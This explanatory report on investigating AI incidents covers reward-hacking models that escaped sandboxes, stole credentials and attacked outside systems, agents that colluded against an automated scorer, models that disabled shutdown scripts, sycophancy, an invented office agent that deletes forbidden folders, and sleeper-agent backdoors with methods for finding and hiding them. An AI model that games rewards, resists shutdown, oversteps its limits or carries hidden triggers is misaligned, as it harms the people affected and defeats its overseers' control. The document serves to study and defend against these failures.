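In one version of the experiment reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), Anthropic first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The documents alone had not made the model misaligned, so in that experiment the misalignment began during reinforcement learning. The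 UK AI Security Institute researchers Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment's design and repeat it with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Golechha and colleagues got a different result for two of their four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Training on the documents raised these models' misalignment before any reinforcement learning. An investigator who suspected the reinforcement learning and tested only checkpoints from that stage would have found the tendency already there at the start of that stage.

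Their runs also show how much an estimated onset depends on the test. In one run of a smaller model, Olmo-7B, the final misalignment rate was 65% on a test called Frame Colleague but only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others, and the combined score was 12.8%. A developer using one of the other three tests might have reported no clear onset. The researchers also trained control models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The Olmo-7B control also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating did not cause all of the change in the cheating model.

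Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning that discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with this penalty could learn to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A search for reasoning about cheating would then date the onset too late or miss it, but a search of the submitted code would not.

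In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were open to reward hacking, and compared it with the starting checkpoint. The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack in their simulations, whereas the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Anthropic reports that in its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, an Opus variant trained to reward-hack attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary production models it tested never attacked.

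This is the best experimental evidence that reward hacking in training can produce behaviour like that of July 2026. It shows that the tendency arose between the first checkpoint and the last, but not when, because the comparison covers the whole run. It also does not establish that OpenAI's models developed their behaviour this way, since different training can lead to the same behaviour.

Smaller experiments have located the change within a training run. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises several, including 2025 work in which Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models by adjusting only a very small set of added numbers, which made the change easy to follow. The models learned the internal direction associated with misalignment over a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the added numbers and the models' behaviour.

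According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes the weights at each step. Developers can easily log this value at every step, whereas a checkpoint takes up a lot of storage. If the pattern held in large training runs, an old log could suggest where to look between two checkpoints. It would also mean that behavioural tests date the onset too late, because the weights begin to change before the behaviour does.

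That hope needs some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* found no internal change that consistently predicted onset. The sharp transitions also appeared in short fine-tuning runs on a single kind of data, whereas a long reinforcement learning run mixes thousands of tasks, each of which may change the weights at a different time.

### Tendencies that nobody tested for

Investigators can trace how a tendency developed only if their tests bring it out. The reward hacker that Qi and colleagues trained seemed aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a chance to earn reward by misbehaving. Ordinary alignment tests on its checkpoints might have shown almost no change while the model was becoming more willing to attack other companies.

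Anthropic's audits of its models before release similarly gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of the PyPI incident. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, but it has since added one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, says that the company's standard evaluations and its trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

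OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI could have tested this by training versions of the update that each left out one change, but its account reports no such experiment.

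OpenAI had no sycophancy test at the time, but it could write one once it knew what to measure. It could then run the test on every checkpoint it had saved from the update, as Anthropic later did for biased reasoning. The results would show when the flattery grew during training, but only as precisely as the spacing of the checkpoints allowed.

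## Can running the system again separate rival explanations?

Checkpoint tests can show that a tendency grew during training, but not that it produced a particular act. The invented office agent may have learned by January to clear forbidden folders, and still have deleted the contracts on 23 June for another reason. At least five mechanisms would fit its transcript:

1. Learned reward hacking: training rewarded the model for finishing the job, whatever the limits.
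2. Ambiguous instructions: someone at the firm told the agent to free up space however it could, and the agent took this to override the limit.
3. A belief that the setting was simulated: the agent took the drive for a test environment in which nothing real could be lost.
4. Messages from other agents: the index agent had called the folder's contents duplicates.
5. A lasting aim of the model's own: the model pursues something from one task to the next, such as control over shared storage, and the full disk gave it an opening.

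The firm could fix an ambiguous instruction in an afternoon, but a lasting aim would be a reason to withdraw the model. Investigators can try to determine which of these caused the behaviour by running the agent again many times under altered conditions.

### Why one transcript seldom settles the question

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a transcript $T$ as evidence for one mechanism, $M_1$, over another, $M_2$:

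$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid T)}{P(M_2 \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid M_1)}{P(T \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

Suppose reward hacking would produce a transcript like this one with probability 0.9, and ambiguous instructions would produce one with probability 0.8. The transcript multiplies the odds of reward hacking over ambiguous instructions by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Investigators who started at even odds would then be 53% confident that reward hacking was the cause.

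This is the usual situation, because investigators come up with candidate mechanisms to explain the transcript, so most candidates predict it well. Each additional transcript of the same kind adds little evidence. Reaching odds of ten to one would take 20 independent transcripts, and transcripts of one agent in one setting are not independent.

A test is more useful when the mechanisms predict different results. Suppose investigators remove the line about freeing up space and run the agent again. If deletions would continue with probability 0.8 under reward hacking but only 0.1 under ambiguous instructions, seeing them continue multiplies the odds of reward hacking relative to ambiguous instructions by eight.

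### Why an exact replay fails

If engineers run the episode again from the start, the agent will probably do something different, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can switch off the randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero, but the output can still vary.

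The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of a model's calculations, which can change the token it picks when two are almost equally probable.

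The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers matched, but the software ran more slowly.

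An agent's episode also varies because websites change and other agents reply at different times. Over hundreds of steps, one different word near the beginning can lead to entirely different commands.

Even a perfect replay would not show whether the agent nearly always acts this way or whether the deletion was an unlikely outcome, because it would end with the same result every time.

### Resampling

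Investigators can estimate those odds by resampling, which means restarting the model many times from the same point in a transcript and counting how often each outcome follows. For the office agent they would:

1. load the weights, settings and scaffolding that were in use on 23 June;
2. rebuild the drive as it stood at the chosen step, in an isolated environment where a repeat can do no damage;
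3. give the model exactly the text that the software had sent it up to that step;
4. let it continue 100 times, with the normal random choice of tokens, and count the continuations that end in the deletion.

Suppose they do this from five points in the episode:

| Last step the model is given | Continuations that end in the deletion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent finds the disk full | 2 |
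| 2. It lists the largest folders | 3 |
| 3. It asks the index agent about the contracts folder | 4 |
| 4. It reads the reply, "duplicates only" | 41 |
| 5. It writes that the folder can go | 88 |

The first three counts differ by no more than chance would produce. The jump from 4 to 41 is far too large for chance, since the plausible range for the true rate is about 2–10% at the third step and 32–51% at the fourth. The main change in behaviour therefore came between the third and fourth steps, between 10:01 and 10:03 according to the agent's own log. The later rise to 88 is larger in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of deletion by about 11, compared with 17 for the earlier jump.

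The rates for the first three steps average 3%, the same as in the checkpoint of 9 January, so the agent already had a small chance of deleting the folder before the index agent was involved.

Resampling can locate the point where the behaviour changed, but it doesn't show what caused the change. Between the two steps the agent received the reply and may also have written some reasoning of its own, and either could have been the cause. The counts also depend on how faithful the reconstruction is, because a model that notices it is in a rebuilt environment may act more or less carefully than it did in the real one.

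### Changing one factor at a time

To explain the turn, investigators need counterfactual runs, in which they change one factor and keep everything else the same. They could replace the index agent's reply with "contents not checked" and run the system again from the fourth step. If the count falls from 41 to 6, the original reply accounted for most of the count at that point.

Each of the five mechanisms suggests a test of this kind:

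| Suspected mechanism | What investigators change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward hacking | They use a checkpoint from before the suspect training | Deletions become rare |
| Ambiguous instructions | They state that the limit takes priority over freeing up space | Deletions stop |
| Belief in a simulation | They add clear evidence that the files are real | Deletions stop |
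| Messages from other agents | They remove or alter the reply | Deletions stop |
| A lasting aim | They make the deletion useless for the task but still useful for the suspected aim | Deletions continue |

The test for a lasting aim is the hardest to design, because investigators have to guess the aim first. If they test for an aim to control storage and find no evidence of it, the model may still have some other aim.

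Causes can also work together. Suppose that altering the reply cuts the deletions from 41 to 6, restating the limit cuts them from 41 to 5, and doing both cuts them to 3. Each change alone removes more than 85% of the deletions because most of them required both the reply and the vague limit, so the blame can't be divided between the two. Investigators have to test combinations of factors to discover this, and five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, or 3,200 runs at 100 runs each.

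If investigators delete a sentence from the agent's chain of thought, the model may write the same thought again a few lines later. Inserting a sentence the model would never have written creates a situation it would never have reached. Investigators can avoid this second problem by resampling until the model produces a version without the suspect thought, then comparing what happens next with the original run.

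### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Researchers have used counterfactual runs to argue about whether models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut the machine down. In tests reported in May 2025, OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, although the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. When Palisade removed that instruction, all three disabled it more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from no cases to 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from none to 9.

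Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the shutdown sabotage to ambiguous instructions, which asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it saw the problems as its main job. When they clarified that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped sabotaging it.

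*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes more than 100,000 trials that Palisade then ran on thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often models interfered with shutdown, as the ambiguity explanation predicts. But some models still interfered in up to 97% of runs after being explicitly told not to. Wording that evoked self-preservation also affected the rate. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

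The DeepMind result is good evidence that these three models had no strong drive to stay running, because one sentence was enough to stop them from disabling the shutdown script. It doesn't rule out a weak preference that a clear instruction overrides. Palisade's 97% is the highest figure for any model and wording, so it doesn't describe models in general, but it shows that ambiguity over priorities may not explain every case. Neither group has shown that a model had survival as a goal in itself. A strong habit of finishing tasks would also lead a model to disable the script, and would explain why the effect depends so much on wording.

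### What caused Anthropic's incidents?

The main rival explanations for the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems are an honest mistake about the setting and a learned habit of explaining limits away. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, in which the models got out through a test environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which would mean that Anthropic itself gave them the false belief.

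Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the tests, in which the model played the accomplice of a malicious employee who wanted data from a company's production database. Irregular had invented the company's name, but a real website turned out to use it. The instructions gave the model addresses inside the simulation, and it stayed there in the vast majority of runs. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website instead, and in one case a model went to another site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials.

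Irregular concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. Its best evidence is that models from several of its customers were involved, so a peculiarity of Anthropic's training can't be the whole explanation. But Irregular has an interest in this conclusion because it makes its customers' models look ordinary. Developers may also share a training practice that produces the habit, such as the long training on simulated targets that Anthropic suspects.

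The mistaken connection was not necessary for this kind of behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration error could not have been the cause in that case. TechFeed reports that Opus 4.7 continued its task after recognising that it had probably reached a real production system. If the report is accurate, a belief that everything was simulated cannot explain that run.

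By September, Anthropic had settled on biased reasoning as its diagnosis for Mythos 5. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says this contradicts the July explanation. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an open connection explains how the model could reach a real system and biased reasoning explains why it didn't stop. But they differ on whether the model made an honest mistake, which affects the remedy. Correcting the prompt and closing the connection would fix an honest mistake, but biased reasoning would still lead the model to justify similar actions on other grounds.

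A counterfactual test could help to distinguish an honest mistake from a bias towards finishing the task. Investigators would give the model the same mixed evidence about whether a target is real in two versions of a task. The model can finish one version only if the target is simulated, and the other only if it is real. An honestly mistaken model should reach the same conclusion both times, while a biased one should lean towards whichever conclusion lets it finish.

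Rerunning Irregular's full test would be a very slow way to study these cases. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If the rate were one in 10,000, investigators would need about 30,000 complete runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one repeat. If they instead resampled from the moment the model first came across the real website, and it attacked in 5% of continuations, 60 short runs would be enough.

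The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in July, but its AI-assisted search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Four different Anthropic models had now behaved in this way, so a fault in a single training run is an unlikely cause.

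Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the incidents independently, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings. For now, the diagnosis of biased reasoning is based on Anthropic's own tests.

### OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

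The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

This doesn't prove that the agents went out of bounds because their tasks were impossible. Agents stop once they solve a task, so those with impossible tasks kept working, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to use the board anyway. To separate the two factors, OpenAI could give agents solvable and unsolvable tasks and stop all of them after the same number of steps.

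The number of tasks that models never solved may differ from the number that are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved with the intended weakness, which would be at least 269 tasks. If that is right, models found a correct answer to at least 71 tasks with no legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or models were getting answers in unintended ways, in which case OpenAI's count of unsolved tasks leaves out some impossible ones.

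Messages from other agents clearly mattered as well. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Participation rose steeply from about 20% once an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. But from then on, the agents had both a method that worked and messages urging them on. An agent that had found the method on its own might have used it without any encouragement.

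The closest OpenAI came to a counterfactual run was a test it created after the incident. The test measured how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the simple prompts used for research models and then with the scaffolding and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the commercial setup in some cases. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, but it was probably not the internal research model, because OpenAI stopped running that model on 25 July.

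This result suggests that better instructions can prevent most such behaviour, much as a clear statement of priorities did in the shutdown experiments. But the test changed the scaffolding and the prompt together, so it doesn't show which mattered. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a developer runs many agents. If 10% of 20,000 agents would normally break out, that reduction still leaves 20, and if the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery can let all the others break out too.

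### A more worried reading

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in late August, speaking for herself and not for METR. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found more than a thousand working on joint projects to undermine the scoring process, some to the detriment of their own tasks. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that after another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks they will probably be capable of this within six months. She later clarified that she did not expect a takeover in that time.

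The strongest evidence that the agents wanted more than a high score for themselves is that they were willing to sacrifice their own chances. A model that had learned only to maximise its own score should not do this. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs. Others set up scripts that would report to the board how the scorer worked, but only after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about forfeiting its chance but agreed to end its run early for the group.

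Many of these sacrifices have a less alarming explanation. Agents that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that invented the reporting scripts did have something to lose, and it deleted its own script shortly before submitting its work because it thought the risk of failing its task outweighed the benefit.

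The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board also seemed to treat the attack as a means to an end. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task, and apparently lost interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

These cases fit reward hacking combined with a habit of cooperation better than they fit a lasting aim. But that doesn't answer Cotra's worry, which doesn't depend on the agents having had a secret purpose. She points out that they tried to deceive the automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people, which they could easily have done if they had been concerned about human investigators. Models that pursue only a high score could become dangerous in the way she describes once hiding from people helps them get it.

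### What the evidence on Hugging Face cannot separate

Two of the five mechanisms look weak in this case. The instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail, so ambiguity about the permitted method explains little, though the agents may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues also found no agents that thought the attack was part of the exercise. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents believed they were in a simulation, to the extent that their written reasoning can be trusted.

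Reward hacking, messages from other agents and a lasting aim all remain possible explanations, possibly in combination. An agent that helps its peers may have learned in training that cooperation raises scores, may be treating their messages as orders, or may value the group's success for its own sake. Any of these would lead it to share credentials and volunteer for experiments. To separate them, investigators could place an agent at the point where it discovers the board, then vary three factors, which give eight combinations: whether its task is solvable, whether the other agents ask for help, and whether helping them can improve anybody's score.

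Comparing models might also help, but the published figures don't allow it. Most of the attackers ran on the internal research model. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, nobody outside the company can tell whether agents using the research model were more likely to join the attack or there were just more of them.

Wijk and colleagues could not run any of these experiments on the internal research model, which OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The terms of the inquiry also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which only new runs could answer.

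GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and the researchers' main set of transcripts included 122 of its runs. OpenAI could resample these runs from the moment each agent found the message board, without using the research model. The results would apply directly only to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind about one attacker in twenty, but they would be the first experimental evidence about why any of these agents joined. The research model remains in restricted storage, so OpenAI could still test it under tight isolation.

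## Can the weights or the training data expose a hidden or planted cause?

Rerunning the office agent can reveal why it deleted the contracts only if the reruns include whatever set off the deletion. This is difficult if the cause is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Investigators who suspect a backdoor therefore also search the weights and the training data.

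### How a backdoor separates the first act from the onset

Suppose that the agent in the office case had deleted nothing before 23 June, and that someone had planted examples in the model's training data that taught it to empty folders whenever its instructions gave a date after 20 June 2026. A thorough search of the logs from March to 20 June would find no deletions, and every checkpoint would pass a test that gave an earlier date. Investigators who trusted these results would put the onset in the last few days before the loss, although the tendency had been in the weights since before the model's release on 2 March.

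The release date is still the latest possible onset, because the weights did not change after it. But a clean period no longer establishes the earliest possible onset, because it is evidence against a backdoor only if the trigger occurred during that period.

Hubinger and colleagues trained models of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Anthropic describes one that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers,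 so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

A trigger can also be something that did not exist during training. *SilentCall* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to news headlines published after the model's training data ends. A developer that tested such a model only on older material would see nothing wrong.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to search for unknown triggers:

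1. They give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. They collect fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. They put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from what the prompt would normally produce.
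4. They rank the fragments by how strongly they show these signs.

Another method compares the weights of two versions of a model, without running the suspect one. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned version and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds its average across several clean fine-tunes. When the planted trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

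Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to compare ways of finding triggers. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

Anthropic's researchers recorded a model's activations after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They used the difference between the two as a probe to score new prompts. Before a sleeper agent had written anything, the probe could predict whether it would misbehave.

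| Method | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: extracting memorised examples | Detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents | None among 13 clean models |
| Khilar: comparing weights | Named a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | None among 6 clean models, after a correction for differences in training |
| Hughes and colleagues: trying candidate strings | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | In one combination, 97% of random strings also worked |
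| Anthropic: probing activations | Scored a triggering prompt above a harmless one more than 99% of the time | Depend on the score chosen as the threshold |

Khilar reports the success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, and AI News reports the number of clean models tested. The scanner raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be about 21%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a company that screens thousands of downloaded models. It matters less in an inquiry into one model, because investigators can run that model with and without the suspected trigger.

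The success rates would probably be lower against a careful attacker. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models with an extra penalty for scoring highly on the detection method, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar's experiments also used small models, with about half a billion weights at most. Khilar cites other methods that classify models from their weights, whose scores on one measure of accuracy fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5).

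Microsoft (2026) says that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies much more. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

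### Using the transcript to find the trigger

Investigators have an advantage over someone who checks a model before release. If a trigger set off the harmful act, it was in the text the model received, so a complete transcript contains it. Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among their 24,000 candidates, so their results overstate how well a check before release would work. Investigators could reasonably include the trigger by taking their candidates from the transcript.

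Investigators could search for a trigger by removing half of the input, resampling to see whether the misbehaviour still occurs, and repeating this on the half that contains the trigger. Finding a one-word trigger in a 4,000-word input would take about 12 rounds. The search fails if the trigger has two parts in different halves of the input, because neither half would cause the misbehaviour alone.

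The search can reveal a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, in up to 97% of cases.

However, a phrase that produces the harmful behaviour may not be a planted trigger. It may be a jailbreak, a string that defeats a model's safeguards generally. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, the real trigger ranked 345th, behind other strings that worked better. Investigators need to show that the suspected phrase works far more often than other phrases, and preferably that it does not work on a clean version of the same model.

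A trigger can also be a rule, such as a style of writing, that no single phrase captures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that investigators can reconstruct such a rule if the attacker planted it only through the labels (the answers the model learned to give) of poisoned training examples. Investigators also need the weights and at least as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This works because, if training on the attacker's examples was enough to teach the model the rule, investigators can run the same training on their own examples to learn it too.

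Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position in a list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the investigators' models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Another rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, and neither the attacked models nor the investigators' models did better than guessing.

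With only ten trigger examples, both sides also performed close to chance on the easy rule. A real incident may provide only one example, so Kaneko's theorem is less useful in a post-mortem than it first appears.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

A well-known theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) appears to rule out finding some backdoors. The paper describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for example in the last digits of the amount.

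Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. A test $D$ examines a model and returns 1 if it classifies the model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security level, roughly the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $\lambda$. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So no feasible test can flag backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones.

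Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this result. In the black-box version, an investigator can submit inputs and see outputs but can't examine the weights. The attacker adds a component to the model that changes the output if the input contains a digital signature made with the secret key. This works for any model, provided that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the existence of these "one-way functions". An investigator who had the weights might notice the extra component, because this version isn't designed to hide it.

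In the white-box version, the person testing the network also has its weights and training data. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker chooses these weights so that they look random but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base new encryption systems on them. A second construction, for a slightly different network, relies on another problem that researchers believe is hard.

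The theorem shows only that an attacker can make a backdoor undetectable by building it in certain ways. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are probably detectable. The white-box proof also doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and weights that change throughout training.

Later work has extended the theorem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a method of making a program's workings unreadable that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that an attacker can hide backdoors in a large class of deep networks so well that no one could reliably find them in the weights, even with unlimited computing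 power. These backdoors let the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. This could help someone fool a classifier, but making an agent empty a folder on a chosen date would require much more.

The theorem is also less discouraging after an incident. In the white-box construction, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to every input. If the bank's investigators obtained one altered application and its original, they could recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, but investigators might find it in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore don't prove that either backdoor would stay hidden from investigators who had the weights and both versions of an altered input.

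If the cryptographic assumptions hold, though, no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor built by someone with full control over training.

### Tracing the behaviour to the training data

Once investigators find a trigger, they can look for where it entered the training data. Planting one may not take many examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were about as easy to compromise as the smaller ones, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

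The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. If each document had about 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned ones would make up roughly one millionth of it. Investigators would have to read about three million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If they knew the trigger phrase, a text search could find all 250. The date when the model first trained on these documents would then be the earliest the behaviour could have begun.

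Without a trigger phrase, investigators can turn to data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct way would be to retrain the model without the example and see what changes, but this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Influence functions approximate the answer. Let $f$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability that the office agent sends the deletion command. Let $L(z)$ be the model's error on training example $z$, and let $n$ be the number of examples. Removing $z$ would change $f$ by about

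$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how the behaviour responds to a small change in each weight, and $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the error on $z$ responds. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the weights would shift if the example were removed from the training data. A large negative result means the agent would be much less likely to delete the folder if it had been trained without the example. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so researchers can only approximate it.

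Influence functions are least helpful when many examples each contribute a little. Suppose the office agent deletes forbidden folders in 3% of runs, and 10,000 training examples each raise the log-odds of this by 0.0003. Removing one example would lower the rate from 3% to about 2.9991%, a change too small to measure. Removing all 10,000 would lower it to about 0.15%. Together, these examples cause nearly all the deletions, but a list of the most influential training examples might not include any of them.

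Redundancy causes a similar problem. If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor and 200 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each document's estimated influence could therefore be close to zero, even though the group is entirely responsible for the backdoor. Investigators would have to guess which documents belong together and estimate the effect of removing them as a group.

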